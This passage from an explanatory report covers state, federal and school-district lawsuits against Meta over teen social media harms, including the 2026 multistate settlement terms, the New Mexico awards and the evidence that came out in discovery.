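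In June 2026, the judge rejected another attempt by Meta to end the case before trial. She found genuine disputes about whether Meta had deceived the public, whether its design was harmful and what it knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). On COPPA, she ruled that if the law applied, Meta had not met its requirements for notifying parents and getting their consent. The jury would mainly have to decide whether the law applied.

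The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. By then 29 states remained in the federal case, and the other 25 expected later trials. Meta had estimated in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought such a sum unlikely or even impossible (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

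Béjar, the former engineer whose story Horwitz had told in 2023, was among the early witnesses. He testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and judged its products by how often and how long people used them. The states also used Meta's internal studies to argue that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted.

On 25 August the states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close Instagram. They accused him of promoting it in public although very few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Under their deception theory, the states had to prove only that Meta had misled people about how much the feature helped, not that it was useless. Mosseri defended Meta's record on child safety. The jury never reached a verdict, because the two sides filed a settlement early the next morning.

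### The money

News reports gave several totals for the settlement, mostly because they counted different things. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) put it at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas had not joined the 2023 lawsuit and announced its own agreement for more than $1 billion. Meta (2026) included Texas, for a total of about $18 billion and 48 states.

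PPC Land (2026) added up the payments in the settlement's exhibits. The attorneys general's figure matches the yearly payments plus a smaller sum for an unrelated dispute over user data that Meta had shared with firms such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $11.7 billion | Guaranteed yearly payments to the 47 states, D.C. and three territories |
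| $16.7 billion | Those payments plus $5.0 billion that depends on Meta's competitors |
| $17.1 billion | All of the above plus $459 million for the Cambridge Analytica dispute |
| About $18 billion | All of the above plus Texas |

Another $75 million covers the states' legal costs. Meta has to pay the $5.0 billion only if, within ten years, Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits for teenagers and the most profitable of them also agree to pay the states.

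The guaranteed part is therefore about $12.1 billion before Texas and legal costs. Meta will pay most of it over ten years, at roughly $1.2 billion a year, which is about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The sum is very large for a state consumer-protection case, but Meta can easily afford it.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August, within hours of its announcement, after questioning lawyers about its details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), though some of the states' announcements describe it as awaiting court approval. It took effect the next day. States that were not in her case need a judgment from their own courts before Meta pays them. Meta denied all the allegations and admitted no liability.

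### What Meta has to change

The new rules apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook combined, which only a parent can relax
- a block on both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., again unless a parent lifts it
- no push notifications at night or during school hours, with exceptions such as security alerts
- hidden like counts, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
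- the option of a feed that shows posts from friends and followed accounts in date order
- stronger checks to find teenagers who claim to be adults and children under 13

Most of the rules last ten years, but the daily limit and night block last only five unless Meta's competitors adopt similar ones. An independent auditor will report to the states on whether Meta complies. Time spent on messages or on videos at least 22 minutes long does not count towards the two-hour daily limit, so a teenager who has run out of time on Reels could still watch a long video.

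Several of these rules closely match the unsealed evidence. Meta now has to block cosmetic-surgery filters for teenagers, after Zuckerberg had vetoed a ban on them. The limits on notifications address a practice that a Meta vice president called abuse. The 2021 story on teenage girls is relevant to the rules on filters and like counts, since it was mainly about body image and social comparison. But the states' investigation produced more specific evidence for the filter and notification rules.

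The settlement also goes further than KOSA on age checks. Within a year, Meta must use at least one method to estimate or verify the age of every user in the participating states. A commercial method may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Critics of KOSA feared that platforms would check everyone's age to avoid liability. Meta has now agreed by contract to do so, while Congress is still debating the bill.

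The deal also ended the separate state cases in Massachusetts and Tennessee. Tennessee had published an unredacted version of its complaint in January 2024, and its trial was under way when the settlement came. The settlement did not end the suits by individuals and school districts.

### Florida and New Mexico

Florida had helped to lead the 2021 investigation, but it was one of two states that stayed out of the settlement. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal "weak" and said Meta would not buy his state off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*. In October 2026 he asked a state court to order age verification and limits on addictive features, arguing that the settlement showed Meta was able to make such changes (Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*). Meta would struggle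 to claim that rules it is adopting in 48 other states are impossible in Florida, though it can still argue that the law does not require them.

New Mexico had already won in court. It sued Meta in 2023 over child sexual exploitation and mental health, accusing the company of concealing what it knew about both. In March 2026 a jury found thousands of violations and imposed a $375 million penalty. In early August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm to young people, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). He also limited under-18s to 90 hours of use a month, restricted their use of AI chatbots and required warnings on the platforms.

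The time limit is looser than the settlement's, at about three hours a day instead of two, but the money is far greater for the state's size. New Mexico's two awards total $942 million, while Illinois, which has about six times as many people, will receive at most $768 million under the settlement. New Mexico had little reason to give up its awards for a share of the settlement unless it expected to lose them on appeal. Meta said in March that it would appeal the verdict.

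New Mexico's suit has more in common with Horwitz and Blunt's June 2023 story than the multistate complaint does. The suit and the story both dealt with how Meta's platforms expose children to sexual predators, and both drew on test accounts. New Mexico's investigators posed as children to see who would approach them, whereas the reporters examined what Instagram would recommend to someone interested in sexual content involving children. The suit came about six months after the story, so the reporting may have encouraged the state to look into the problem, but the shared subject and the timing are much weaker evidence of influence than what the attorneys general said in November 2021.

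## The school districts' lawsuits and the documents they cite

About 1,200 American school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, which owns YouTube. They argue that the companies designed their platforms to keep children using them compulsively. They say this made many pupils anxious, depressed or disruptive, and left schools to pay for counselling, discipline and lost teaching. Unlike states suing over deception, the districts have to prove that the platforms harmed pupils and show how much that harm cost.

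### The Seattle complaint

The Seattle School District, which ran 106 schools with about 49,300 pupils, filed one of the first of these suits on 6 January 2023 (Seattle School District, 2023). Its only legal claim was public nuisance, which in Washington state covers conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community. The district asked for damages and a court order making the companies deal with the problem.

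The district said it had hired counsellors, trained teachers to spot symptoms, repaired damaged property, confiscated phones and investigated threats made on social media. It employed 133 counsellors and 62 psychologists but still could not meet demand, and a counsellor at one high school called the waiting lists "astronomical".

The district also argued that the companies knew, or should have known, what their platforms would do to pupils. Nearly all of the district's evidence from inside Meta on this point came from the Facebook Files. The table compares that material with the other evidence in the complaint.

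| Allegation about Meta | Material from the Facebook Files | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted children under 13 | "Valuable but untapped audience"; playdates as a way to win users; strategy papers on preteens | Surveys showing that under-13s used Instagram |
| It courted teenagers | A 2019 presentation on Instagram's appeal to young people | Marketing papers published by The New York Times |
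| It knew Instagram harmed teenagers | The "one in three" slide; the March 2020 presentation; the 2019 survey | Haugen's Senate testimony |
| It knew which features did the harm | Slides on Instagram's feed, Stories and Explore pages | None from inside Meta |
| It built feeds and notifications to hold attention | None | Former employees' public accounts; psychology research |

Without the leak, the district would have had no internal document showing that Meta wanted preteens, knew of the harm or knew which features were responsible. Its case against Meta would probably have resembled its case against Snap. To argue that Snap knew it was harming children, the district cited senators' questions, bills in Congress and published research on people who seek surgery to look like their filtered photographs.

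The district's lawyers were careless with some of this material. In a footnote, they credited The New York Times with the phrase "valuable but untapped", which came from Wells and Horwitz's story in the Journal. More seriously, they wrote that about 13% of teenage girls on Instagram said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-harm, and that 17% said it worsened eating issues. They left out that these percentages covered only girls who had already reported the problem, although they cited the copy of the slides in which Meta's notes explain this.

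The complaint also quotes Haugen's testimony to Congress about anorexia content and describes the senators' test accounts. Near the start, the district presented its suit as an answer to President Joe Biden's call in his 2022 State of the Union address to "hold social media platforms accountable". The district left out the part of that sentence in which Biden credited Haugen.

The leak gave the Seattle district's lawyers evidence against Meta, but the district might have sued anyway. The number of its pupils who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness had already risen by about 30% between 2009 and 2019, and the district also sued Snap, against which it had a weaker case.

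The number of districts citing the Journal is also a poor measure of its influence. Kent School District (2023), near Seattle, sued the same companies three days later through the same law firm. Its complaint and Seattle's were both 92 pages long, so the lawyers probably reused much of the text. If hundreds of districts cite the same stories, that may reflect the choices of a few law firms.

### Design, content and cost

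Some observers at first doubted that the suit would succeed. Johnson (2023), in *Seattle public schools’ lawsuit against media giants like TikTok, Instagram and Facebook*, described its legal prospects as uncertain. Techdirt's *Seattle School District Files Laughably Stupid Lawsuit* (2023) was harsher, calling the suit a waste of taxpayers' money and arguing that research did not support its premise.

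Section 230 was the most obvious legal obstacle. The district argued in advance that its suit concerned the companies' own conduct: how they designed and marketed their platforms, what they recommended, and the filters and notifications they created. It called their recommendation software "content neutral" because it promotes whatever keeps a user watching.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the complaint, which focuses on what children saw, including a "corpse bride" diet of 300 calories a day. If an equally endless feed of football clips would not have harmed a girl, the posts caused at least part of the harm, and Section 230 may still apply. The argument is stronger for lost sleep, because a pupil who scrolls until 3 a.m. will be tired at school whatever the videos were about.

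In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled feature by feature on suits by individual young people. She held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms, but she allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance filters. In October 2024 she took a similar approach to the school districts' suits and let much of their negligence case go ahead. A state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed districts' suits that June, largely because the direct injury was to pupils and not to schools. Most districts were in the federal litigation, so Gonzalez Rogers's ruling allowed their claims to continue.

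Each district must also separate the cost of social media from the cost of everything else that troubles children, and Seattle's own evidence shows how hard this is. It cited a national survey in which more than two-thirds of public schools said more pupils had sought mental health care since the pandemic began. The district argued that children had spent more time on social media during the pandemic, which is true, but they had also spent months away from school and friends. Seattle would also have employed many of its counsellors without Instagram.

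The Facebook Files were little help with this problem. A slide about body image may show what Meta knew, but not how much a school in Seattle spent responding to the harm or how to divide that cost among four companies.

### The filings of November 2025

In 2023, Seattle's lawyers had quoted documents that Horwitz published. By late 2025, discovery had given the districts' lawyers access to Meta's own files, which provided much better evidence than the leak. On 21 November, Motley Rice, a law firm representing the districts, filed a long account of what it had found. Horwitz (2025) reported on the filing for Reuters the next day in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, quoting documents that the districts' lawyers had obtained.

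The new filing dealt much more with what executives did. According to the copy of the Reuters story in The Tech Oversight Project's *Bombshell Emails Expose Meta’s Laissez Faire Sex Trafficking Policy, Lies to Congress* (2025), the lawyers alleged that Meta:

- designed safety features for young people to be ineffective and rarely used, and blocked tests of features that might slow growth
- removed users for attempted sex trafficking only after catching them 17 times
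- knew that its efforts to increase teenagers' engagement also showed them more harmful content
- stalled work on keeping predators away from minors for years because of concerns about growth

They also quoted a 2021 text message in which Zuckerberg said he wouldn't call child safety his top concern when he had other areas he was "more focused on like building the metaverse". In 2023, Seattle's lawyers could quote Meta's researchers, but they had no messages from Zuckerberg about how much child safety mattered to him.

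The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, also highlighted a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users. Meta's researchers classed 58% of them as having some level of social media addiction, but almost all of these cases were mild, and only 3.1% of users had a severe problem. The survey covered Facebook users in general, so it doesn't measure the rate among schoolchildren.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the lawyers had relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". He called the company's safety work broadly effective and said its current policy was to remove accounts as soon as someone flagged them for sex trafficking. The underlying documents were not public when the story appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

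The allegations were harder to judge than those of 2021 because readers in November 2025 had only the passages that one side's lawyers had picked. In 2021, anyone could compare the Journal's account of the Instagram slides with the slides themselves, and critics soon noticed that the samples were small.

Even so, two days after the story appeared, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, reprinted it with an appeal to Congress to pass KOSA. Horwitz's reporting may have brought the allegations to more people, but any reporter could have covered the court filing.

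### The 2020 Facebook study

One allegation concerned Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta's scientists worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, to measure how deactivating Facebook affected people. Those who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in the filing.

The districts' lawyers alleged that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Stone said Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

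An experiment like this can be much better evidence of cause than the 2019 survey. If researchers randomly choose who stops using Facebook and compare them with people who keep using it, a difference between the groups is probably due to stopping. Horwitz does not say in his story whether Meta's scientists did this, how many people took part, or how old they were.

Meta's objection has some merit. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and then report that they do. But Meta could have investigated this, for example by asking participants beforehand what they expected, and if the lawyers' account is right, it chose not to.

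The study shows very little about teenagers on Instagram. It was about Facebook, and Reuters corrected an early version of the story to remove references to Instagram. In the survey Seattle cited, 62% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Instagram and only 32% said they had used Facebook. A week is also too short to show how years of use affect a child.

That also weakens the lawyers' allegation that Meta misled Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The Tech Oversight Project traces that statement to written answers Meta gave the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2020. If no teenagers took part in Project Mercury, the answer may have been literally true, but it would still have left senators unaware that Meta had a way to test for such effects and had found some among its users.

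### A verdict in Los Angeles and a settlement in Kentucky

Thousands of cases have joined the MDL since 2022, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026), but the first jury to rule on a claim of social media addiction sat in a California state court. On 25 March 2026, it found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Settles First Case Over School Costs Tied to Youth Mental Health* (2026). Her lawyers also relied on internal company documents.

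The verdict, which Meta said it would appeal, suggests that jurors will accept a claim about design when they hear such evidence, but it doesn't show which documents persuaded them. It is also only a partial guide to the districts' cases, because a district has to prove an effect on many pupils and then on its own budget, not just harm to one person as the woman did.

Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky district with about 1,600 pupils in six schools, was due to be the first to go to trial, in Oakland in June 2026, as a bellwether for the other districts. It wanted more than $60 million, including money for a 15-year programme to counteract the mental health and learning problems it blamed on social media, according to Fortune (2026).

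The companies had picked Breathitt to go first, arguing that it was typical of the many small rural districts that had sued. Plaintiffs' lawyers were therefore surprised when all four companies settled before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. Meta settled last, on 21 May. The companies did not disclose the terms, but records later showed that Meta had paid $9 million, according to The Star (2026). The four companies paid $27 million in total.

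The settlement is large for a district of this size, at nearly $17,000 per pupil. At the same rate, DeKalb County in Georgia, another plaintiff, would receive about $1.5 billion for its more than 90,000 pupils. But the companies probably paid extra to avoid a second defeat so soon after the one in Los Angeles, and they are unlikely to offer every district as much. The settlement covers only Breathitt, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would concentrate on the other 1,200 districts.

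Lawyers use bellwether verdicts to estimate what similar claims are worth, but Breathitt's case gave them only a settlement amount. No jury decided whether Meta's documents prove what the districts' lawyers say they do, whether the platforms' design harmed Breathitt's pupils, or how much of the district's spending social media had caused. Meta continued to deny the allegations. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial, or a strong one to avoid a larger award, and $9 million is small enough for Meta that either reason could explain the settlement.
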